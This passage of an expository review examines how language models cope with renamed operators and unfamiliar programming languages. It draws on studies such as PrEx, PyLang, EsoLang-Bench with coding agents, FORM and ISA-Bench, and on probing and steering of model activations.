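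A renaming can therefore do more harm when more answers depend on the changed symbols. This is also why the swap did less harm when Thimmaiah and colleagues asked for lists of rules than when they asked for final values. Most answers in PrEx do not depend on the swapped symbols either, so a small loss in this task is weak evidence that a model can set aside what it has learned about operators.

### Why a stray `break` is harder to spot

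New symbols can lower scores more in PrEx because they replace the symbol at fault in four of the six classes: division, remainder, `break` and `continue`. The largest drop on the human-written programs was about 59 points, for Ministral 3 14B without chain-of-thought under K rules.

In Marinov and colleagues' breakdown, new symbols reduced accuracy more for misplaced `break` and `continue` than for arithmetic faults or undeclared variables. How each fault looks probably explains much of this difference. A model trained on C has learned that `break` belongs inside a loop or a similar structure, so it can detect the word alone on a line outside one without applying any rules. Renaming with new symbols removes this clue by replacing the word with a single character, while the swap leaves it intact.

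C\* has three single-keyword statements: `break`, `continue` and `halt`. A program may use `halt` anywhere, so a lone symbol followed by a semicolon doesn't by itself make a program invalid. The model has to look up which of the three statements the symbol stands for and then check whether it is inside a loop. Renaming `while` makes the second step harder too.

Renaming leaves more clues to the other faults. In `3045 ■ 0`, the zero is still visible, so a model may guess that the symbol means division before looking it up. An undeclared `y` and the word `int`, which declares variables, both stay the same, so the model can find this fault by comparing the names in the program with those in the declarations, without interpreting any of the new symbols.

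The choice of symbols may also have made the two keywords harder to tell apart. The paper's table of symbols shows a check mark for both `break` and `continue`. The two are presumably different characters, since otherwise nobody could tell which rule a program violates, but such similar-looking characters are a poor choice for a test that requires the right rule number.

Some small models scored lower than they would have by calling every program valid. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B scored 6% with K rules and new symbols, while that strategy would have scored about 17%. It must therefore have failed on most of the valid programs, either by reporting errors they didn't have or by giving answers in an unusable format. On invalid programs, a model that correctly reports an error can still pick the wrong one of K's 36 rules.

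### The right fault with the wrong rule number

Marinov and colleagues sorted the errors of the three strongest models into four types: calling a faulty program valid, calling a valid program faulty, recognizing that a program is faulty but citing the wrong rule, and giving an answer that the marking script could not read. Each model gave 5,832 answers on the human-written programs, across both rule formats and all three spellings, and got between 661 and 1,028 of them wrong.

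In most of these errors, the models called a faulty program valid, which happened 509 to 779 times per model. This fits the explanation for the swap, because a model that reads a disguised division as multiplication would make this mistake. R1 Qwen 32B's accuracy figures suggest that about three quarters of its errors on these programs occurred under the swap.

Wrong rule numbers were less common, with 63 to 169 cases per model. The researchers looked at the shortest programs on which each model failed, and two of them show how this happens. Both are only five lines long. In the first, `continue` stands outside any loop, which breaks Rule 76 of the small-step rules:

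```
                  χ = ε
------------------------------------------
 < continue :: SL, σ, χ >  ⇒  < ERROR, σ, χ >
```

The condition `χ = ε` means that no loop is running, and `SL` is the rest of the program. Rule 73 is the same except that it has `break` in place of `continue`. Qwen2.5-Coder 32B recognized that the program was invalid but cited Rule 73. The other two models cited the right rule.

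The second program sets `ans` to 0 and then computes `156 % ans`. All three models identified the remainder by zero, but R1 Qwen 32B cited Rule 24 instead of Rule 23. Rule 24 describes an unrelated step in evaluating a negative number. The model's explanation was essentially correct, so it seems to have diagnosed the fault but output the next rule number in the list.

This kind of mistake is weak evidence of whether a model relies on the usual meanings of symbols. It also has little effect on the scores for the human-written programs. If the researchers had accepted any rule number once a model recognized a faulty program, the strongest models' average scores would have risen by only 1 to 3 points.

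### Longer programs

R1 Qwen 32B correctly judged the validity of 90% of the random programs under the standard small-step rules, even though half of them have more than 780 lines. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model of the same size, predicted all the final values in only 15% of the random programs. Judging a program is evidently much easier than running it, because a model can often find a fault without working out the value of every variable.

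Both renamings still caused large losses. These are the percentages of correct answers from the three strongest models on the random programs:

| Model | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols | K: standard | K: swap | K: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 32B | 90 | 57 | 57 | 89 | 58 | 68 |
| Ministral 3 14B, chain-of-thought | 76 | 51 | 52 | 88 | 54 | 66 |
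| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, chain-of-thought | 77 | 44 | 29 | 73 | 48 | 24 |

The swap lowered all six scores by between 25 and 34 points, well above the 16.7 that division by zero could explain. The random programs have many nested loops and conditions, so a model that falls back on the ordinary meanings has more chances to misjudge which lines run. But long programs also make it harder to keep applying any new definition, and the scores do not separate the two causes.

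The gap between the renamings was narrower on these programs. Across all models, scores fell by an average of 21 points under the swap and 26.3 under new symbols. Marinov and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to lower starting scores. This is plausible for weaker models, since Qwen2.5-Coder 7B already scored close to chance with the standard rules, so its score could hardly fall further.

The types of error changed as well. On the programs that a model had translated from C++, 695 of R1 Qwen 32B's 822 errors came from calling faulty programs valid. The researchers suggest that models tend to accept code that looks like ordinary C. On the random programs, wrong rule numbers became much more common, with 597 to 1,003 cases per model, or about 10% to 17% of all answers. Accepting any rule number would therefore raise these scores considerably.

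The answer key for the random programs may also contain mistakes, because the researchers took the answers from the script that inserted the faults instead of running the faulty programs. Under the rules of C\*, a division by zero or a misplaced `break` stops a program only if execution reaches it, and much of the code in the random programs never runs. If the script put a fault in code that never runs, a model that correctly traced the execution would call the program valid and be marked wrong, while a model that merely spotted `/ 0` would be marked right.

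## Writing programs in an unfamiliar language

Most tests that supply a language's rules give the model a finished program to run or judge. In practice, people more often want a model to write the program, sometimes in a language that barely appears in its training data, such as a company's internal language. Models that solve nearly every problem in Python can solve only a few per cent in such a language. But these languages usually differ from Python in much more than spelling, so a low score alone is weak evidence that unfamiliar spelling is the problem.

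### PyLang: familiar spelling, fewer tools

In *Syntax Without Semantics*, Bannihatti Kumar, Makhija and colleagues (2026) invented a small language called PyLang, so that no model could have seen it in training. PyLang is almost the reverse of a renamed language, because it keeps familiar syntax but lacks most of the tools that programmers rely on. It looks like JavaScript, with curly braces, semicolons and the keywords `function`, `if` and `while`, and `+` still adds. But it has no `for` loops, no classes and no standard library, so it has no built-in way to sort a list, split a line into words or turn the text "42" into the number 42.

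In Python, `n = int(input())` reads a number. A PyLang program receives its whole input as one piece of text and has to build the number digit by digit, roughly like this:

```
n = 0; j = 0;
while (j < len(s)) {
  digit = 0;
  if (s[j] == "1") { digit = 1; }
  if (s[j] == "2") { digit = 2; }
  ...
  n = n * 10 + digit;
  j = j + 1;
}
```

PyLang solutions are three to five times as long as Python ones, and every extra line is another chance to make a mistake. Some familiar expressions also behave differently than they do in Python. For example, reading a list position that the program never filled returns a huge negative number, whereas Python would stop with an error.

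The test has 352 problems, of which 251 come from programming contests and 101 from MBPP, a collection of short everyday tasks. A solution counts only if it passes every test case. The prompt contained the complete source code of the PyLang interpreter, which defines the language exactly, and asked for a program without any explanation. With some further help in the prompt, these were the percentages of problems solved:

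| Model | PyLang | Python | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 46.6 | 85.5 | 38.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0 | 87.5 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.1 | 78.7 | 27.6 |

GPT-5.4's Python score is uncertain. The paper also reports 45.5% for the contest problems and 83.1% for the MBPP problems, which would average about 56%, so one of the figures must be a misprint.

### What the model needed besides the rules

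Sonnet 4.5 did much worse when the interpreter's source code was all it had. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried adding two kinds of help:

| Added to the interpreter's source code | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.5% |
| A rule about indexing | 37.4% |
| Code snippets | 40.3% |
| Both | 58.0% |

The indexing rule concerns lists of lists. Most languages let a programmer write `arr[i][j]` for item `j` of list `i`, but PyLang requires two steps, `temp = arr[i]; val = temp[j]`. Sonnet 4.5 often wrote the one-step form even though the interpreter it had been given could not run it. This resembles the errors in operator swaps, where models also follow familiar languages instead of the supplied definition. It is weaker evidence of a prior, though, because it is harder to work out from an interpreter's source code that a form is missing than to read a sentence that forbids it. The printed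 version of this prompt also warns against comments, which PyLang doesn't allow, so the indexing rule may not account for the whole gain. For the older Sonnet 4, adding the rules without the snippets lowered the score from 12.5% to 8.2%.

The snippets show how to split input into lines and words, convert text to a number and add an item to a list, which makes up for some of the library functions missing from PyLang. Part of the gain from 16.5% to 40.3% therefore comes from replacing those functions and is unrelated to how the language looks.

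### The right algorithm in a faulty program

Sonnet 4.5 solved 112 problems in Python that it failed in PyLang, and eight in PyLang that it failed in Python. To find out why, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge whether the programs in each pair used the same algorithm. On a sample of 50 pairs, its verdicts matched the majority of three human annotators 94% of the time.

In 84 of the 112 cases (75%), the failed PyLang program used the same algorithm as the working Python one. Of these programs, 38 printed a wrong answer, 21 used the forbidden form of indexing and 12 printed nothing. Only 18 cases used a different algorithm, and the remaining ten were unclear. Across all problems, Sonnet 4.5 chose the same algorithm in PyLang as in Python 79% of the time, about the same as the 80% for Java and C++. Unfamiliarity with PyLang hardly affected which algorithm the model chose, but it often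 kept the model from implementing it correctly.

Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues argue that the missing library cannot explain the whole drop in scores. On 238 problems whose Python solutions make little use of built-in functions, Sonnet 4.5 still scored 28.2 points lower in PyLang. But at least 137 of those 238 must be contest problems, since only 114 problems are outside the group, and nearly every contest solution in PyLang has to start with hand-written code for reading the input. The comparison therefore doesn't remove the effect of the missing library.

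### Training on PyLang

The researchers also fine-tuned three sizes of the open model Qwen3, which means they trained the finished models further on a smaller set of examples. One copy of each learned from 2,250 problems with PyLang solutions, and another from the same problems with Python solutions. These are the percentages of test problems solved before and after:

| Model | PyLang before | PyLang after | Python before | Python after |
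|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0 | 36.1 | 47.7 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 38.6 | 52.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.4 | 47.2 | 54.0 | 63.6 |

Before training, between 77% and 100% of the PyLang programs broke the language's grammar. After training on a couple of thousand examples, fewer than 5% did, but the models' solve rates were still 12 to 19 percentage points lower than those of their Python counterparts.

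Several other training methods did not close the gap either. One rewarded programs that passed their tests, and another had the models describe an algorithm before coding it. With the second method, Qwen3 32B scored 50.6% in PyLang and 52.0% in Python, but the gap was this small mainly because its Python score was 11.6 points lower than with the simpler training.

The fine-tuned models also failed in a different way from Sonnet 4.5, which generally chose the right algorithm but wrote a faulty program. Among the problems that Qwen3 32B solved only in Python, its PyLang program used the same algorithm as its Python program in 40% of cases. For the 8B model, the figure was 27%.

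This matters for the paper's claim about the models' internal activations, the numbers a network computes between its input and its output. The researchers compared the PyLang and Python versions of Qwen3 8B using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether inputs that one model represents as similar are also similar in the other. A score of 1 means the two arrangements match. The two fine-tuned models scored about 0.97 or higher in every layer reported. In the last of these layers, they scored 0.99 against each other but only 0.63 and 0.66 against the original model. Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues conclude that both models solve problems in much the same way internally and differ only when they put the solution into code.

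The almost perfect CKA scores are poor evidence that the two 8B models share a strategy. Both models started from the same network and trained for the same 105 steps on the same problems, so one would expect their activations to be similar. CKA can also miss small differences that decide which token comes next, and the researchers caution that similar geometry does not guarantee similar function. Most importantly, the two models chose the same algorithm for only 38% of problems.

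### Brainfuck and other strange languages

PyLang removes tools from a familiar kind of language. Sharma and Chopra (2026), in *EsoLang-Bench*, went much further and used esoteric languages, which people design as jokes, puzzles or experiments. The best known, Brainfuck, has eight single-character commands and a long row of cells that each hold a small number. This program adds 3 and 4:

```
+++>++++[<+>-]<
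```

A plus sign adds one to the current cell, and `>` moves one cell to the right, so the first part puts 3 in one cell and 4 in the next. The code between the brackets repeats until the current cell is zero. Each round moves left, adds one, moves right and subtracts one, so the loop adds the 4 to the first cell one unit at a time and leaves 7 there. Brainfuck has no variables or functions, and a program must read and print multi-digit numbers one digit at a time.

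In Brainfuck, as in an operator swap, `<` and `>` no longer compare numbers. Learning the language's eight commands is easier than writing whole programs with nothing else. The other four languages are just as far from Python. Befunge-98 programs run in two dimensions across a grid of characters. Whitespace programs consist only of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Unlambda builds everything by applying a few functions to each other, and Shakespeare programs are plays whose characters set each other's values through dialogue.

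The benchmark has 80 problems in four levels of difficulty, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In the esoteric languages, with full documentation in the prompt, five models including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 0% and 11.2%. GPT-5.4 scored highest, solving nine problems in Befunge-98 after up to five rounds of feedback from an interpreter. No model solved a problem above the easiest level in these languages. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

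### Rare or simply hard?

Sharma and Chopra attribute the collapse mainly to a lack of training data. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, they counted 684,596 repositories labelled as Python, 2,028 as Brainfuck and only 11 as Shakespeare.

One objection is that these languages are hard by design. The perfect Python scores show that the problems are easy in Python, where one word sorts a list, but not that sorting is easy in Brainfuck, where an experienced programmer with the manual open would also struggle. Sharma and Chopra partly concede this. They call the benchmark hard "by construction" and attribute this more to the languages' exotic design than to the shortage of training data.

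In reply, they point out that AI systems have solved olympiad problems and open questions in mathematics, so difficulty alone should not push scores into single digits. That comparison is weak because finding a clever proof, though difficult, doesn't require keeping thousands of pointer movements consistent.

Their own data also fit the scarcity explanation only loosely. Befunge-98 has fewer repositories than Whitespace (86 versus 125), yet models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace. The researchers attribute the Whitespace result partly to the language's ban on visible characters. Even when told to write nothing visible, models added introductions and formatting marks, which the interpreter rejects, so the problem lies in the language's form as much as its rarity.

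Sharma and Chopra acknowledge that proving their explanation would require a controlled experiment, such as one that uses an invented language of matched complexity and varies how much of it models see in training. A renamed version of an ordinary language partly meets this requirement, since it is exactly as complex as the original but absent from training.

### Agents that generate the code

The low scores came from models that could write a program and, at most, revise it a few times. In June 2026, a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), tested six coding agents on the same problems. The agents could edit files, run code any number of times and keep their files from one problem to the next. Each agent could submit up to three solutions per problem, and a solution had to pass six hidden tests.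 The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow.

The table gives the percentage of problems solved. For comparison, the first row shows GPT-5.4's best results from the original benchmark, where it was not working as an agent.

| Model | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, prompting only | 0 | 2.5 | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 agent | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98.8 |
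| Claude Opus 4.6 agent | 100 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent | 100 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini agent | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 agent | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 agent | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

GPT-5.4 went from failing almost every problem to solving almost all of them. The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 largely by writing Python programs that generated the code, and they fixed bugs in the Python rather than in the generated code. Nothing in the prompt suggested this technique, which is known as metaprogramming.

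Opus 4.6 switched to this method on the fourth Brainfuck problem, which asks for the sum of two integers. Its first attempt, 1,884 characters written by hand, failed the hidden tests. The model then wrote a Python library that tracks the current cell. If the program is at cell 2 and the Python code calls `goto(5)`, the library writes `>>>`. Other functions set a cell to zero or copy a value. The resulting Brainfuck program was 24,500 characters long and passed. Opus 4.6 reused the library for later problems.

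### How much the generators explain

To test how much this technique mattered, Sharma and colleagues required the two strongest agents to write Brainfuck directly. Opus 4.6 then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The technique also worked with generators written in languages other than Python. With JavaScript, Opus 4.6 solved 63 problems and GPT-5.4 solved 77, and with Rust they solved 55 and 79.

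The ban also took away the agents' access to the command line, so part of the drop may come from losing other useful scripts, such as those for testing. Even so, GPT-5.4 solved 29 problems by writing Brainfuck itself, compared with at most five in the original benchmark. Generating code therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the improvement. The rest presumably comes from working on a problem for longer, with more test runs and notes from earlier problems.

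A further experiment examined what the weaker agents were missing. Some received written advice based on the strongest agents' work, such as to use a generator and build reusable parts. Others also received a library of such parts, without solutions to any of the problems. These are the numbers of problems solved out of 80:

| Agent | Brainfuck: no help | With advice | With library | Befunge-98: no help | With advice | With library |
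|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, but the library brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck. The PyLang snippets had a similar effect on Sonnet 4.5. Both models could use working code that they had failed to write reliably themselves. Haiku 4.5 could not even use the code it was given, and unlimited test runs did not help it.

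Tools are therefore not enough without a strong model. Earlier results on the *EsoLang-Bench* project page included two coding agents, and the better one scored only 13.8% in Brainfuck.

The agent results show that these models can score higher than the original 0% to 11% in an unfamiliar language. The original scores still hold for the condition they measured, where a model has little opportunity to test its code. The agent study also gives a reason to doubt that PyLang's 30-point gap would remain if models could run their programs, although nobody has tried this.

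The results don't show that the agents had become fluent in Brainfuck. With a generator, a model can keep working in Python, where its priors are correct, and have a script produce the Brainfuck. The agents may also have already known the technique, since programmers have long written programs that produce Brainfuck. Sharma and colleagues could not inspect the training data.

For Whitespace, the role of generators is unclear. The study's main text suggests that agents could often write it directly, but according to an appendix, a script has to produce it because ordinary editing tools tend to corrupt the invisible characters. If the appendix is right, the jump from 0% to 100% may be mostly due to agents having a reliable way to write spaces and tabs.

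### Rare languages given with documentation

Physicists have used FORM, a rare programming language, since the 1980s to simplify enormous formulas. A FORM program consists largely of rewriting rules, such as `id f(x?,y?) = g(x,y)`, which replaces every `f` of two arguments with `g`. In *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning*, Chargeishvili (2026) found that without documentation, no model tested wrote a valid program for any of 100 tasks. He concludes that FORM is practically absent from training data. But on another set, three large open models solved seven to nine of 22 tasks without documentation, so they must have learned some FORM.

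The models improved a great deal when the prompt included the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide. The best, GLM-5.2, got 75.5% of 664 tasks with a known answer right. Chargeishvili then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, which had scored 0%, on 4,633 checked examples, and it reached 97.7% without the guide.

However, that model had trained on similar tasks. When tested on 44 programs from an independent tutorial, it wrote 19 that ran, but only six gave the right result. GLM-5.3, with the guide, wrote 24 that ran and eight that gave the right result. As with PyLang, learning to write valid code was much easier than learning to write correct code.

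Documentation and examples seem to help most when the language is close to one the model knows. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* (Wang, Amjith and colleagues, 2025) covers four unusual languages, including the Python-based Minipy and Pyth. Adding a model's own solutions to the prompt, after a person had checked them, raised accuracy from 51% to 65% in Minipy and from 16.7% to 30.8% in Pyth. In EsoLang-Bench, examples raised accuracy by less than one point on average. Sharma and Chopra suggest that examples let models reuse what they know about Python, which doesn't help in Brainfuck. The two studies used different problems and models, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

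*ISA-Bench* (Pola, Majumdar and Balasubramanian, 2026) uses another group of rare languages, from five puzzle games in which players program an imaginary machine. In one game, the only instruction subtracts a number and may then jump to another line, so a player has to add `b` by subtracting its negative. Fourteen open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters received the full instructions for each machine. The best, Gemma 4 31B, solved 23 of 92 tasks at the first attempt and 56 within five, with error messages between attempts. Nine of the models solved less than a quarter of the tasks, and none solved any task in a game about drawing pictures.

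The most common result of a first attempt was text the game could not parse as a program, which happened in 41% to 89% of attempts, depending on the game. The researchers treat unfamiliar syntax as a major cause, but by their own breakdown, only about half of these failures came from breaking the language's rules. In another 39%, the model used up its 4,096-token limit on reasoning and never wrote a program, and in the remaining 11% it put the program in the wrong format.

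Two AI judges also rated the models' plans higher than their programs in all five games. This fits the PyLang finding that models can choose a workable approach and then fail to code it. But a response that ran out of tokens could earn points for its plan and none for its program, so the token limit widened the gap.

### What a pure renaming would reproduce

A renamed Python would keep every operation, and each solution could have the same structure and number of lines as before. The difficulties described above would carry over to different degrees:

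| Difficulty | Example | Would the renamed Python have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missing operations | No way to sort or convert text in PyLang | No |
| A different way of computing | Brainfuck's cells, FORM's rewriting rules | No |
| Much longer programs | 24,500 characters to add two integers | No |
| Falling back on familiar forms | Writing `arr[i][j]` in PyLang | Yes, such as writing `while` for its replacement |
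| Unfamiliar symbols and words | Invalid instructions in the puzzle games | Yes |

Most of the collapse in Brainfuck and Befunge-98 probably comes from difficulties that renaming would not reproduce. In PyLang, the errors most like those in a renamed language are using forbidden indexing and using keywords that PyLang lacks, which together make up 23 of Sonnet 4.5's 112 extra failures, or about a fifth. This is only a rough guide, because the prompt had already warned against the indexing, and renaming would change every line of a program instead of an occasional expression.

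The Isabelle experiment is the closest available test of writing under a pure renaming. Random keywords lowered GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's scores by between 7 and 21 points. These drops are substantial but far smaller than the fall from 100% to 11% or less in EsoLang-Bench. Training would probably reduce them, since the Qwen3 models learned PyLang's grammar from 2,250 examples, and Sun and colleagues' models did about as well in the respelled SimPy as in Python.

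An agent could avoid the loss altogether by writing and testing its program in ordinary Python, then using a short script to apply the renaming map. This is a simple form of metaprogramming, much easier than generating Brainfuck. A renaming test that allows such scripts would show whether the agent finds the shortcut, but not whether it can work in the new spelling.

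## What models represent internally

When a model gives the wrong answer under a swap, it may never have registered the new definition, or it may have computed the right value and then lost it. The answer alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers study the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, about 30 in a mid-sized model. At each token, every layer receives a list of several thousand numbers and passes an updated list to the next layer. The final list determines which token the model writes.

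### Reading activations with a probe

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some fact about a program from a model's activations. To test whether a model tracks a variable `s`, the researcher runs the model on many programs, records its activations after each line, and labels each record with the value of `s` at that point. If the probe predicts `s` correctly in new programs, the activations contain information about the value of `s`.

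A probe may score well by computing the answer itself. If the activations held only a copy of the program text, a powerful probe could learn to run the program, and its high score would not show that the model had done so. A linear probe only computes weighted sums, so it is much less able to do this, but it can also miss information that is there. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) describes a model that was good at following variable assignments. The best linear probe recovered only 30.87% of the variables' values and 8.90% of complete program states, although other experiments in the same study did trace the information through the network.

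A probe can also respond to code that often accompanies the property it is meant to detect. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on five models to recognize a variable's role, such as adding up a total or holding the best value so far. The probes ranked a variable with the role above a similar one without it about 91% of the time, and giving the variable a neutral name lowered this by at most 1.7 points. When the researchers edited programs so that the variable lost its role, the probes usually gave it a lower score but still classified about 70% of the edited variables as having the role.

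### A robot whose commands change meaning

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, designed a control to address the worry about probes. They trained a small, 350-million-parameter model on programs for a robot that moves around a grid of 64 squares. The language has five commands: `move`, `turnLeft`, `turnRight`, `putMarker` and `pickMarker`. Each of the 500,000 training programs had six to ten commands and no loops or conditions. Five pairs of grids preceded each program, each pair showing the world before and after the program ran but none of the steps in between.

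After training, the model wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new tasks. Jin and Rinard recorded its activations as it wrote each command and trained probes on them to predict the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle. The probes predicted these fairly well, which could mean the model tracked the robot. It could also mean the activations held a list of the commands so far and the probe had learned to work out their effects.

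To decide between these explanations, the researchers reassigned the meanings of the commands, worked out where the robot would have been under the new meanings, and trained new probes to predict that from the original activations. For example, a robot that faces north and receives `move`, `turnRight`, `move` normally ends up one square north and one east. If left and right are swapped, it ends up one square north and one west. In a more drastic reassignment, `move` means "turn left" and `turnRight` means "move", so the robot ends up one square west, facing south.

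If the activations held only a list of commands, a new probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the old ones. These are the probes' scores for the robot's current state, which combine the accuracies for position, direction and obstacles:

| Probe | Ordinary meanings | Left and right exchanged | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One-layer network | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
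| Two-layer network | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

Every probe did worse with the new meanings, so Jin and Rinard concluded that the activations held more than the text. The gap in probe performance between the ordinary meanings and those with left and right swapped also grew as the model learned to write correct programs. There was no such gap early in training, when the model at one point answered every task with nine `pickMarker` commands.

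The control is also a renaming test. Like Thimmaiah and colleagues' swap, it keeps the program text and changes the rules, but the probe, rather than the model, has to learn the new rules. An older control, which gives the probe random labels to learn, could not serve the same purpose. Random labels follow no rules, so a probe would fail to learn them even from a perfect record of the commands.

The larger drops in the last column are weaker evidence than they appear. That reassignment makes two commands turn the robot left and two turn it right, so it is not one-to-one. With four turning commands instead of two, the robot's direction is probably harder to work out from a list of commands. Exchanging left and right avoids this problem, but it lowered the scores by only 1.7 to 5.9 points. The drop should be small even if the model does track the robot, because a probe that can find the robot's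 real position can often reflect it to get the new one.

The prompt also contained the final grids, which match the ordinary meanings. If the activations held a copy of those grids, that copy could have helped the probes more with the ordinary meanings than with the new ones, even if the model had not tracked the robot step by step.

If Jin and Rinard are right, their model represented more than the text of its programs, but what it computed depended on what the commands had always meant in training. If those meanings were swapped, such a model would have to override the ones it had learned. The experiment doesn't test whether it could, because nobody told the model about the new meanings.

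### What programs in different languages share

Later studies of large models trained on many programming languages commonly find that activations depend on spelling mostly in the first and last layers. Li and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's activations before and after changing a program's naming style or spacing. The activations had almost nothing in common in the first layer, became similar in the middle layers and diverged again at the end. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) likewise reports that concepts shared between programming languages appear in the middle layers, although some neurons specialize in a single language.

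Similar activations don't show what a model uses to produce its answer. The two PyLang and Python models described earlier had nearly identical activations but often chose different algorithms. A stronger test, known as steering, is to change the activations and see whether the output changes as expected.

### Steering the function and the language separately

In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (October 2026), Christensen, Ray and colleagues used steering to test whether models represent what a program computes separately from the language it is written in. They worked with ten languages, including Python, Java, Rust and Haskell.

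The researchers first needed to find a place in the prompt where a model stores its task. Each prompt described a function, named a language, and ended with the same formatting instructions. Once the model had read the prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the description, so it had to write the program from the activations at the shared ending. They tested 26 models on 310 tasks, and the best coding models kept much of their performance.

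They then steered the three models that did best, Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3.6-27B. They also steered RWKV7-13.3B, which carries all earlier input forward in a single running memory. As a control, they used Pythia-6.9B, an older model with little training on code.

Suppose the prompt asks for a Ruby function that adds up the digits of a number, and the researchers want the product of the digits instead. They calculate the following edit:

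```
edit = average over languages other than Ruby of
       (activations for "product" − activations for "sum")
```

Subtracting within each language should cancel whatever is specific to that language and leave the difference between the two functions. The researchers add the edit to the activations for the Ruby prompt and let the model generate code. If the model represents functions the same way across languages, it should write a Ruby program that computes the product, even though the edit was computed without any Ruby prompts.

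This is largely what happened. The researchers counted a program as correct only if it passed all six tests. Edits from other languages generally worked almost as well as edits from the language of the prompt. When the prompt named neither a function nor a language, two separate edits could supply both. Adding a third edit, for whether the program used a loop or called itself repeatedly, worked much less often. None of these edits worked with Pythia.

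The steering experiments used only four functions, all of which process the digits of a number, and most conditions had just 36 trials. The prompts also described each function in the same English words for every programming language, so an edit may partly carry the meaning of an English phrase rather than something the model learned from code. When the researchers varied the wording, steering still worked, but less often.

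The method also depends on where a model stores its task. Edits to the end of the prompt largely failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, which may store the task elsewhere.

### Carrying a new function into other languages

In another experiment, Christensen and colleagues replaced the English description with a program. Two of the functions computed simple digit properties, such as the number of different digits, and the other two were arbitrary. One of the arbitrary functions, `kanex`, adds one to every digit before summing, so 472 gives 5 + 8 + 3 = 16. The researchers copied the activations from a prompt with an example in one language into a prompt that had no example and asked for a different language.

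They did this only where the model could already write the function after losing access to the example. RWKV, with its running memory, did not need this block. The table adds up the results for the four functions, each with 90 pairs of languages:

| Model | Pairs that qualified, out of 360 | Correct programs after the transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 282 | 263 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 260 | 248 |
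| Qwen3.6-27B | 177 | 173 |
| RWKV7-13.3B | 307 | 307 |

The transfer almost always worked for pairs that qualified, and the models never produced the right function without the transferred activations. The success rates provide little information about the pairs that didn't qualify, which made up roughly half of Qwen's pairs.

The models were not simply storing the example's text. In a test where the example and the answer were in the same language, Gemma-4-31B copied the example exactly in 39 of 40 cases when the example was visible. When its activations were transferred instead, it never copied the example, but 32 of its 40 programs were correct. RWKV still copied the example in 35 of 40 cases, so its memory may hold something closer to the text.

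The arbitrary functions were more fragile. When the researchers averaged Gemma-4-31B's activations for `kanex` over examples in several languages, the model wrote an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, without the part that had been added to the familiar function.

The researchers also fine-tuned models on nine Python examples of one invented function at a time and tested them in the nine other languages. The stronger models wrote each function correctly in more than one of those languages, while Pythia learned it only in Python. This is good evidence that what a model learns in one language can affect others. But one function, `vantril`, just counts distinct digits, which these models could surely do already. For functions like this, they mainly had to learn a new name for a familiar computation.

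### The right representation and the wrong output

These results are hard to explain if models process each language only by its spelling. Ruby and Haskell write the same computation very differently, so a change that came only from Haskell's symbols should be useless in Ruby. The results also fit the finding that the strongest models do only slightly worse on short programs when the symbols are new, since a model that already represents addition only needs to connect `★` to it.

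But a model may have learned that connection separately for each familiar language, from a huge number of examples. The ten languages in the steering experiments are all well known, and a plus sign adds numbers in nearly all of them. The experiments don't show that a model can use a rule in its prompt to connect a symbol to a different operation. A shared representation could even make a swap harder to follow if the plus sign automatically activates addition.

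A model can also have the right information and fail to use it. *From Brewing into Resolution* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied short Python programs whose answer was a single digit. The researchers checked whether a linear probe could read the correct answer from the activations at each layer of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They also moved those activations into a prompt without the program to see whether the model's remaining layers could produce the answer from them.

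In 25.4% of programs with two arithmetic steps and 47.5% of those with four, both checks succeeded at some layer but the model gave a wrong answer. Some of these successes could be luck, since there are only ten possible digits, but the main findings held when the checks had to succeed at two or three layers in a row. When the researchers reinserted the earlier activations at a later layer, the model answered correctly in 47.8% of these wrong-answer cases, on average across several kinds of program.

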